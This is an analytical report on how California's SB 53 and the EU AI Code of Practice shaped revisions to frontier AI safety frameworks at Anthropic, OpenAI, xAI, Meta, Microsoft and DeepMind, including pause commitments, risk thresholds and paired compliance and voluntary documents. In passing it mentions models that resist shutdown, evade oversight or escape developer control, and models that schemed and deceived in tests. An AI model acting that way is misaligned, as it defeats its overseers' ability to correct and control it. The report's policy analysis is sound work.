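| February 2026 | Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Changelog names three laws and codes | Strong |
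| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Voluntary, and Anthropic's reasons concerned competition | Weak |
| 2 March 2026 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework 1.1 | Added a risk that the EU Code lists, but the changelog cites threat models | Moderate |
| 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 to 3.4 | Voluntary | Weak |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Not close to a deadline | Unclear |
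| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Not close to a deadline | Unclear |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI wrote it to meet SB 53 and the EU Code | Strong |
| 8 June and 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework 1.2 and 2 | Mostly followed changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy or threat models | Weak |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Footnotes credit the EU Code | Strong |
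| 7 July 2026 | Naver 2.0 | Neither regime clearly covers Naver | Weak |
| *2 August 2026* | *Commission can enforce the AI Act* | | |

Zhu's list runs to September 2026, so the table may lack later revisions.

Laws clearly prompted Microsoft's and OpenAI's documents, but neither came out within 30 days of any of the three main dates. OpenAI published its framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. xAI's August 2025 framework came out 18 days after the AI Act's duties began, but a simpler reason for its release is that xAI (2025) had promised, in a draft dated 20 February 2025, to publish an updated version within three months.

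The two April 2026 versions are harder to assess. Meta's version included a much looser rule for releasing high-risk models, but SB 53 had already been in force for three months. DeepMind's version was the company's only framework update without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Some developers made no visible changes to their frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA each have only one labeled version on Zhu's list, all from before August 2025. Amazon and Cohere signed the EU Code, and Amazon's public framework still dates from February 2025. That doesn't show that either company broke a rule, because signatories can send updates only to the AI Office, and SB 53 may not cover either company.

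### xAI's December 2025 framework

xAI's revision of 30 December 2025 meets all four conditions. The company changed the document's title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which closely follows the statute's "frontier AI framework". It also stated near the beginning that the document complied with SB 53.

xAI adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe as well. In the August version, xAI (2025) had focused on requests that risked more than a hundred deaths, or over a billion dollars in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. In December xAI instead quoted SB 53's definition in full, with its lower human toll and its inclusion of models that escape their developer's control. It is hard to think of any reason besides SB 53 for xAI to adopt that exact definition two days before the law took effect.

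Several other additions correspond to topics that SB 53 requires a framework to address:

- **Outside standards:** xAI said it refers to standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
- **Cybersecurity:** It listed encryption and access controls among its protections for model weights.
- **Governance:** It made "risk owners" responsible for periodic audits of whether the company was implementing the framework.
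- **Internal use:** It said it reviews catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model extensively inside the company.

Each addition is only a sentence or two, and most of the document is the August text. In Zhu's coding, 39 of the 43 earlier commitments did not materially change. xAI strengthened three, weakened one and added five. It kept both of its numerical limits for deployment. xAI seems to have pasted text from the August PDF, because a stray footnote and page number interrupt a sentence about a biology benchmark exactly where the August version had a page break.

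The same file contains a training data disclosure that xAI issued under another California law, AB 2013. This also suggests that the company was mainly trying to meet its legal obligations before the new year and had not reconsidered how it managed risk.

xAI's next revision, in June 2026, came about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. This time xAI took its terms from Europe, crediting the EU Code in footnotes for its terminology and its four main risk categories. But not all of the new compliance language came directly from the EU Code. A 31-word sentence about weighing residual risk is identical to one that OpenAI had published a month earlier. Borrowed wording can therefore point to a competitor's lawyers as well as to a law.

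### Harmful manipulation

DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a less certain case. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). Google had already signed the EU Code, which came out about ten weeks before the revision and lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

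In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) gave other reasons for the revision: its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists related documents from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), but not the EU Code. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the revision also covered models that might try to stop people from shutting them down. This risk fits the EU Code's loss-of-control category, but DeepMind had an independent reason to worry about it, because some recent models had schemed and deceived in tests.

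DeepMind was also doing its own research on manipulation. In March 2026 it described a study that randomly assigned people to a non-AI baseline, an AI that researchers had explicitly steered, or an AI they had not explicitly steered, and measured attitudes before and after (Google DeepMind, 2026). This makes it more plausible that DeepMind would have added the category without the EU Code, although the company published the study six months after the threshold.

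The evidence for the EU Code's influence is stronger across the industry. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to its framework in February 2026, and Anthropic added it in March. OpenAI included it in its new compliance document in May, and xAI followed in June. All five companies had signed the safety chapter. California's law is an unlikely cause because its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Microsoft and OpenAI defined the risk in nearly the same words, as a strategic distortion of human behavior, and both named the EU Code as a reason for their documents.

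A shared legal requirement explains the pattern better than the other companies copying DeepMind, though they could have been. The EU Code probably influenced which category DeepMind added or when, but DeepMind might well have added something similar without it.

Some companies committed to little when they added manipulation as a category. DeepMind set a capability threshold, which it later called "exploratory". Anthropic described its risk tiers for manipulation as "nascent". Microsoft set no thresholds for manipulation or loss of control, its other new category, and said it was still studying how to evaluate them. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation either, and suggested that monitoring after deployment might address the risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI does not seem to have been eager to add the category. xAI's June framework has separate passages on how the company addresses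 the other three risks, but none on manipulation.

### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft gave the most explicit legal explanation for revising an existing framework. Its changelog describes the February 2026 version as a one-year update following the completion of the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The anniversary may explain the timing, but several of the changes match the laws closely.

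One change is Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews, which the changelog attributes to "regulatory obligations". Microsoft could have kept its old schedule, since neither regime prevents a company from reviewing its framework more often, but it adopted the legal minimum as its own commitment.

Microsoft may already have thought six-monthly reviews were too frequent, in which case the laws gave it a respectable reason to review less often. Even then, the laws influenced the result, because Microsoft chose the interval they set.

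The laws also affected which models Microsoft tests. Microsoft's original framework required an initial assessment of any model that it was optimizing for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, plus any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. The new version covers models that fall under frontier AI laws, as well as some heavily fine-tuned models. Europe's lower compute threshold could bring in more models, but an unusually capable model trained with little computing power might now go unassessed unless a law covers it. If a legislature raised its threshold, Microsoft's commitment could also shrink to fewer models, even if Microsoft didn't revise its framework.

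Microsoft tightened its publication commitment from publishing updates at the time of adoption "where appropriate" to publishing every material revision within 30 days, the same period as in SB 53. Across the whole revision, Zhu coded nine of Microsoft's commitments as weakened, four as strengthened and eight as added.

The laws do not explain all of the weakenings. Microsoft used to repeat its in-depth capability assessments at least every six months, but now repeats them only if a deployed model's risk profile materially changes. In its changelog, Microsoft attributes this decision to "emerging industry standards". The change probably matters more for safety than the review interval does, because a dangerous capability could go unnoticed if nobody recognized that the risk had changed. Microsoft still does a lighter assessment every six months, which reduces that danger.

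### New headings and new duties

Laws have most clearly influenced the form of these revisions, meaning their titles, definitions, risk categories, and descriptions of governance and standards. Adding a heading for manipulation does not by itself require a developer to test for it or to withhold a manipulative model. Anthropic said that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years, and that SB 53 formalized what responsible developers already did. If that is right, the law did more to make Anthropic document its practices than to change them.

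Most of the new duties traceable to the law are administrative. OpenAI promised to assess its framework every year and to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Microsoft changed its deadlines for review and publication.

A few changes affect how companies assess or release models. Microsoft adopted a new scope rule, and in June 2026 xAI promised a full risk assessment every year. xAI also replaced its numerical limits for deployment with the EU Code's test of whether risks are "acceptable", probably the most important change in release rules that is clearly linked to either regime. DeepMind's manipulation threshold would be another example if the EU Code caused it.

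In California, a revision can create a legal duty even if it only describes an existing practice. xAI wrote that it reviews catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company, which may already have been its practice. Once SB 53 was in force, skipping that review could have violated the law.

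## Separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy

SB 53 makes a developer follow its filed framework, so some developers include in it only what they accept as legally binding. They put their other promises, goals and recommendations for others in a separate voluntary policy. Other developers use a single document for both purposes.

Suppose a developer wants to promise a yearly review by outside experts but isn't sure it can always find suitable reviewers. If it puts the promise in its only framework, missing a year violates SB 53 and could bring a penalty of up to a million dollars. With the promise in a separate voluntary policy, the developer would be embarrassed by a missed year but probably wouldn't breach its duty to comply with its framework.

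### Who keeps two documents

As late as November 2025, outsiders could treat each company as having one framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compared companies' policies with the EU Code, listed a single document each for Anthropic (its Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (its Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Anthropic separated the two functions a month later. It announced that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that differed from the law.

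Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current voluntary policy, gives some reasons for the split. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the measures it considers most important, rather than expand "to address every obligation we face". Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" there in a plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. But it acknowledges that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

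OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI designed it to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and continues to use the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. In Europe, OpenAI maintains a third document, its safety framework under the EU Code, and the Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of it.

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI appear to use one public document each. Zhu collected the documents that developers publish alongside their frameworks, and found them only for Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is strongest for xAI, which stated in its main framework that it complied with SB 53, and for Microsoft, which revised its only framework with three laws and codes in mind. It is weaker for Google and Meta. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025, before either regime existed. Any company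 that signed the EU Code's safety chapter could have given the AI Office a fuller, unpublished document.

### Thresholds

Anthropic's voluntary policy covers fewer dangers than its legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's July 2026 account of its commitments, the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

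Some of this difference dates from February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would make sense given the policy's high threshold. A cyberattack that did two billion dollars of damage would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but it would hardly destabilize global systems. The voluntary policy would probably no longer satisfy SB 53 by itself.

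OpenAI's two documents differ more in which models they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, while the voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the law's compute thresholds. A small model that was unusually good at biology might therefore fall under the Preparedness Framework alone. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

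### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic's voluntary policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters on dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass those filters.

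The most demanding measures are mostly recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers of models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund note that the old policy treated this level of security as a company commitment, although an escape clause made it conditional on what competitors did.

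Anthropic lists some ambitious measures of its own for models that could automate AI research. For example, it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. But it draws these plans largely from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it calls "not hard commitments". It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

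SB 53 doesn't require developers to promise to pause or delay. Anthropic could therefore drop a broader pause commitment, and later keep the delay commitments in its voluntary policy, without conflicting with the act.

OpenAI's filed framework has a simpler rule that bars deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels. OpenAI promises to halt development of a "Critical" model only in the Preparedness Framework.

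The Preparedness Framework also contains an exception that the filed framework lacks. As Zhu notes, the exception allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protections. OpenAI's voluntary policy is therefore stricter about development and, on paper, looser about deployment. The difference in deployment rules may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI decides what counts as "acceptable" and could consider competitors' releases in that decision.

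### Security testing

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy dropped a passage about security audits that had been in version 2.2. Zhu compares that passage with the closest surviving text, a clause in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

| | Voluntary policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Compliance framework, version 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commitment | "Develop plans" to audit the security program | Controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
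| Checks on the company's own analysis | Independent validation of threat models and risk assessments, expected | Third-party risk assessment programs |
| Audit of controls | A sample-based audit of whether they work, expected | No sample-based audit mentioned |
| Testing by outsiders | Periodic, broad tests by "industry-renowned" experts with competition records, expected | Penetration testing, with no requirements for who does it |
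| Use of the results | Anthropic shares the findings, and updates on fixes, with management | Anthropic uses the lessons to strengthen security |

The newer clause is weaker in content because it no longer specifies what an audit must include or how good the testers must be. But in the older, more detailed passage, Anthropic promised only to develop plans and said what it expected them to include. The newer clause states a practice as fact, and it is in a document that California can enforce. If Anthropic stopped all independent reviews of its security controls, the Attorney General could treat that as a breach, which was never possible under the older passage.

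Zhu classed the passage as relocated and found that Anthropic's account of the rewrite never connected it to the Frontier Compliance Framework. But Anthropic may not have moved anything. The compliance framework first appeared two months before the rewrite, so it may have contained the weaker clause from the start. Zhu could not check because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions.

The change in wording also does not show that Anthropic now does less testing. In its July account of its commitments, the company said it uses independent assessors to evaluate its cybersecurity measures. The rewrite changed what outsiders can hold Anthropic to, and the company may do more than that.

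OpenAI's filed framework is more specific about security testing. It lists red teaming (simulated attacks), penetration testing, vulnerability scanning, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. An investigator could ask to see the audit report or the certificate. This shows that a company can put precise commitments in a legally binding document, though these may have been easy to make. Many software companies already obtain the same audits and certificates because their customers ask for them.

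### Which document changes first

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its voluntary policy first and its compliance framework later. The table matches the two documents' revisions by subject, based on both changelogs.

| Change to the voluntary policy (2026) | Change to the compliance framework (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, version 3.0: complete rewrite | 2 March, version 1.1: revised risk tiers in all four categories | 6 days |
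| 2 April, version 3.1: how to apply the automated research threshold | 8 June, version 1.2: revised the same threshold | 67 days |
| 29 April, version 3.2: more oversight powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 8 June, version 1.2: matching terminology | 40 days |
| 26 May, version 3.3: threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | 8 June, version 1.2: revised the same threshold | 13 days |
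| 8 July, version 3.4: automated research threshold again | 24 July, version 2: revised the same threshold | 16 days |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can elect members of Anthropic's board. The 40-day gap concerns only terminology. The gaps between changes to the same threshold are more important, and they range from 13 to 67 days.

The evidence that one document led to changes in the other is stronger for July than for March. Anthropic states in its July changelog entry that it revised the compliance threshold to align with the voluntary policy. It doesn't mention the rewrite in the March entry, but a revision of every risk tier six days later is unlikely to be a coincidence.

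On 8 July, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to exclude from its automated research threshold cases where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic decided that these cases would not cross the threshold because it is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If the old compliance threshold covered these cases, Anthropic had to keep applying that threshold for legal purposes until 24 July.

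The reason for the change to the compliance threshold appears only in the voluntary policy's changelog, which gives the question, Anthropic's answer and its reasoning. The compliance framework's changelog only refers readers to the voluntary policy. That reference is probably enough justification under SB 53 while the fuller explanation stays online. If the voluntary policy had changed without explanation, though, readers would learn almost nothing from the same reference about why the threshold changed.

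The voluntary policy is also easier to check because Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions and promises to release each new version by its effective date, whereas SB 53 allows up to 30 days afterward.

Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds in the voluntary policy, then copies the result into the legally binding compliance framework. The framework therefore changes with the policy instead of serving as a fixed legal minimum beneath it. However, the voluntary policy still has no threshold for harmful manipulation, which Anthropic added to the framework in March.

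OpenAI has published only one version of its Frontier Governance Framework, so it is too early to tell which of its documents it will revise first. OpenAI commits in the filed framework to keeping that document "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures" on the two legal regimes. It could break that commitment by changing a relevant practice through the Preparedness Framework without updating the filed text.

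### What separation allows

The best argument for two documents is that a company can promise more in public if failing to keep a promise doesn't automatically break the law. Anthropic's voluntary policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy also commits it to commissioning a third party, about once a year, to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. SB 53 requires neither. Williams and Freund think the content of the Risk Reports broadly matches what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to give regulators, but Risk Reports are public.

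Anthropic is also still experimenting with some of these commitments. For example, it describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment because no established organizations or procedures exist for it. Including such a commitment in a legal compliance document would be risky because each failure to meet it could be a violation.

Separation also makes the voluntary policy easier to revise often, because Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether each change is material under SB 53. And much of the policy is advice to other companies, which would be awkward in a legal document about Anthropic's own practices.

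The drawback is that the legal duties to comply and explain don't cover promises made only in the voluntary policy. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. Anthropic published a very long explanation, but SB 53 didn't require one because the company had kept the policy outside its filed framework.

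OpenAI's case shows how separating the documents can affect enforcement. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint concerned a sentence in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework. If the same dispute arose over a new model, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding or find an equivalent commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework. There is no evidence that OpenAI split its documents because of the complaint, and the EU Code gave it an independent reason to write a new one.

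Legislators could reduce this drawback by requiring large developers to publish a reason whenever they materially weaken any public policy on catastrophic risk. Developers would still be legally required to comply only with the framework they file, so they could experiment with voluntary promises, but they could not drop one without explaining why. Anthropic would have to change little, because it already keeps a public changelog for its voluntary policy.

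### Can a label keep a policy outside SB 53?

SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not by what a company calls it. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as a "framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", which is close to the statute's wording. The law firm Latham & Watkins uses its own term, "enterprise-wide", for the document that SB 53 requires. The term suggests that a company shouldn't file a partial account of its protocols and keep the rest elsewhere.

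There are also good reasons to respect the company's choice. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the penalty applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own AI framework", in the singular. If every document about catastrophic risk counted as part of the framework, a company's internal manuals and research plans might become enforceable too, and its staff would have an incentive to write less down. A company that has filed a complete framework has given the state what the act requires, and the act does not prevent it from promising more elsewhere.

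A court would probably accept the separation if the filed framework was complete without the voluntary policy, but it should be more sceptical if the filed framework depended on that policy. OpenAI's arrangement is vulnerable on this point. Its filed framework says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail about how the company governs deployment. Governance is one of SB 53's ten required topics. OpenAI could reply that its filed framework already has a section on governance and that the appendix is only further reading. But if that section would be inadequate without the appendix, the appendix is arguably part of the filed framework.

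Calling a policy voluntary matters less in Europe, because the EU Code requires a company's framework to be state of the art, and the AI Office could use the company's voluntary policy as evidence of what that means. A signatory would struggle to explain why a safeguard it considers best practice was missing from the framework it gave the regulator. OpenAI faces part of this problem in California, because it committed in its filed framework to keep the document "state-of-the-art". The Attorney General could try to enforce that commitment too, though it would be hard to prove a breach of such a vague standard.

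### False statements in a voluntary policy

SB 53's ban on misleading statements still covers a voluntary policy, but a company does not violate it just by breaking a promise that was sincere when made. The ban may apply once the company has decided not to keep the promise. Suppose a developer promises yearly outside reviews, privately cancels them, and leaves the promise on its website. Readers would reasonably think the reviews were continuing, so the page arguably becomes misleading from the day of the decision. The developer could avoid this by deleting the promise, and SB 53 would not require it to give a reason.

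General consumer protection law works in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated companies that break their own privacy policies as deceiving customers, even when no law required the policy. That approach or California's Unfair Competition Law could also apply to a voluntary safety policy, but the government would have to show that the company's conduct was misleading, unlawful or unfair. SB 53's duty to comply does not require that showing.

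Calling a commitment "voluntary" gives a company little protection against these claims. A shop that advertises a money-back guarantee and never honors it has misled its customers, even though it was free not to offer one. Specific disclaimers protect a company better. Anthropic tells readers that its Roadmap goals are not hard commitments and that it cannot promise to follow its industry recommendations unilaterally, so readers would have trouble arguing that it had misled them about either. Its promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees has no such qualification. If Anthropic stopped sharing the reports but left the promise online, it could face a claim under any of these laws.

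## Whether having to explain a change deters weakening

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its filed framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a reason. Supporters of the law expect that having to give a reason will still prevent some weakenings. Anthropic made this case when it praised the law for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

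The important word is "quietly", because a company may still abandon a commitment openly. For openness to put companies off, five things have to be true:

1. The duty to explain reveals weakenings that would otherwise have escaped notice.
2. Someone whose opinion matters to the developer learns of the change.
3. That person or group can do something the developer would dislike, such as resigning, buying from a competitor or proposing a stricter law.
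4. The developer expects to lose more from this than it gains from the weakening.
5. The developer can't avoid the loss by giving a bland explanation.

Some simple arithmetic shows which weakenings the duty could prevent. Let G be the developer's gain from weakening a commitment and C the cost its audience would impose if it noticed. Let q be the chance that the audience notices without a legal duty, and p the chance that it notices with one. The duty changes the developer's decision only if:

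qC < G < pC

If a weakening would cost the company $10 million when noticed, and the duty to explain raises the chance of notice from 30% to 90%, the duty deters weakenings worth between $3 million and $9 million to the company. Smaller gains weren't worth the risk even before the law, and for larger ones the company will make the change and explain it. The duty deters almost nothing when a change is so conspicuous that everyone would have noticed it anyway. So it should matter most for obscure changes of modest value.

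### From a published reason to a real cost

Obscure changes are the easiest for a company to leave out of its justification. In the revisions Zhu traced, developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings. Conspicuous changes tend to attract attention even without a law. In April 2025, before SB 53 existed, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Still, SB 53 makes the company publish the new text, so anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. That makes even changes the company doesn't mention more likely to be noticed, though a full list of changes would help more.

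People may not read the published explanation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which disclosure laws fail. The law may not require the information its goal depends on, what companies publish may go unchecked, or accurate information may not change anyone's behavior. The paper is about AI training data, but it draws on research about disclosure in general. American home loans, for example, have involved 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending.

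Their remedy is to write disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. Safety frameworks already have such readers, including Zhu and the Midas Project. These readers have far less to review than food regulators, who face hundreds of thousands of label claims, so a few specialists could check every revision by a dozen AI developers.

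However, the people who read frameworks closely are rarely the people who buy AI models. Shen and colleagues cite Fung and colleagues' review of 18 transparency policies, which found that disclosure works when it changes what users do and their behavior in turn changes what companies do. Customers can exert that pressure only if they have an alternative, and they have none if every leading developer has a similarly weak commitment.

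Employees' reactions are probably a stronger deterrent than a critical article, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and losing even a few could hurt more. Legislators matter too, because a company that drops its promises gives them a reason to impose stricter rules.

Even so, no amount of embarrassment is likely to outweigh the gain from dropping a very burdensome commitment. A leading developer that paused for a long time could lose its place in the market. Most commitments are much less burdensome. Hardly any company's future depends on whether it repeats a test every six or twelve months, so mild criticism might be enough to protect such a commitment, if anyone noticed the change.

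The best direct evidence that having to explain a change deters weakening comes from inside Anthropic. In May 2025 the company published a report on its safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the company's voluntary policy, has written that when staff considered changing those safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thought this helped discourage changes that increased risk, though it didn't rule them out.

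No law required that report, and Karnofsky was describing changes to safeguards, not to the wording of a framework. His account still shows that the prospect of explaining a decision can affect it, at least in a company where many staff care about safety. It also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on public outrage, since a colleague asking "how would we explain this?" may be enough.

A company that expects criticism can give a vague reason for a change. Shen and colleagues warn that developers may respond to transparency laws with disclosures that technically comply but tell readers little. Developers could also disclose too much, listing every trivial edit so that the important one is hard to find. After a rule required food companies to disclose sesame, an allergen, more labels listed it, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

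Because SB 53 bans misleading statements, giving a false reason for a change is riskier than giving a vague one, but only if someone checks. American food regulators found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. According to Shen and colleagues, regulators later stopped random sampling, and the Food and Drug Administration won only two injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

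### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, is the best-known weakening of a safety framework. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. The new version removed that language. Because the policy is voluntary, the case shows what happens when a company chooses to explain a change.

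Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous evidence:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- **Politics:** Governments had come to favor competitiveness over safety, so Anthropic could not count on regulation to make its rivals take the same precautions.
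- **Cost:** One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure of its policy and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. A company in that position can weaken a commitment either openly or by interpreting it loosely. A duty to explain changes could push companies toward loose interpretation if it makes only open weakening harder.

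Karnofsky defended the change in his own name. He argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments by pressuring staff to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could have forced the company to pause. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, since some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and the public would probably consider it alarmist. He wanted readers to judge revisions on their merits instead of presuming that any loosening was dishonorable.

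Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked. The company seems to have found it hard to drop this commitment even without any legal duty. This probably delayed the change, but did not stop it.

Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a prominent promise. But they thought the alternatives were worse, because pausing would have made Anthropic fall behind, and using the old policy's escape clause would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic honestly change the promise rather than leave it in place and break it, and they noted that the company had not lowered any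 existing safeguard.

Critics on the forum LessWrong were harder to persuade. One recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy bound the company to the mast, and argued that a promise a company can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the policy. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Other critics worried that if no company committed to showing that its models were safe, releasing them without proof would become standard practice.

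Anthropic therefore lost some trust among people who follow AI safety closely, but it does not appear to have lost customers over the revision. The accountancy firm KPMG, for example, is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees.

Government officials were pushing Anthropic toward weaker safeguards. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic's policy update coincided with a meeting between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth reportedly told the company to roll back safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* relays an Axios report that the White House might ban government use of Anthropic's products in the same conflict.

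That dispute concerned military use, and Anthropic did not mention it among its reasons for dropping the pause commitment. But it shows that the officials with the most immediate power over Anthropic's revenue were unlikely to punish the company for weakening a safety policy, and an audience can deter weakening only if it wants the commitment kept.

Version 3.0 is a poor test of whether having to explain a change deters smaller changes. The pause commitment was potentially so expensive, and so well known, that a duty to explain would not have made a difference.

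### Meta replaces "Do not release"

Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 is a better test of SB 53, which had by then been in force for three months. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers models trained with at least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition closely follows the statute, so Meta probably wrote the framework with SB 53 in mind, although Meta does not say that this is its filed framework.

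The table compares its rules for dangerous models with those in the previous version, published by Meta (2025).

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: label | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| High risk: action | Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels | Deploy only after validating that mitigations reduce risk to moderate or lower |
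| High risk: access inside Meta | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" |
| Critical risk: label | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Critical risk: action | Pause, and develop no further until Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks from the labels. Under the old version, staff already had to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and Meta could presumably have released the model after that. Under the new version, release is the expected outcome instead of the exception, but Meta must also validate its mitigations. The change for critical models matters more, because it replaces a firm instruction to pause with a judgment about what is acceptable. Meta also broadened one part of the critical category. A model used to qualify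 only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat, and now it also qualifies if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one.

Meta disclosed the new labels in its changelog, which lists what changed but not why. The framework commits Meta to including "a justification for the modification, as recorded in the change log" with each update. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement published the next day, called the framework "more rigorous" and did not mention the changed release rule. Its remark that advanced models need an approach to safety that "scales with the technology" might count as a justification for the new version as a whole, but it gives no reason for loosening this rule.

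Hardly anyone seems to have reacted to the new rule, and no customer or official appears to have objected publicly. The announcement accompanied the launch of a new model, Muse Spark, and Fortune (2026) focused on how the model's benchmark results compared with its rivals'. Fortune also reminded readers that Meta had once manipulated published benchmark results, so journalists do hold some past conduct against the company. A commenter on one AI safety forum was surprised that nobody was discussing the model at all.

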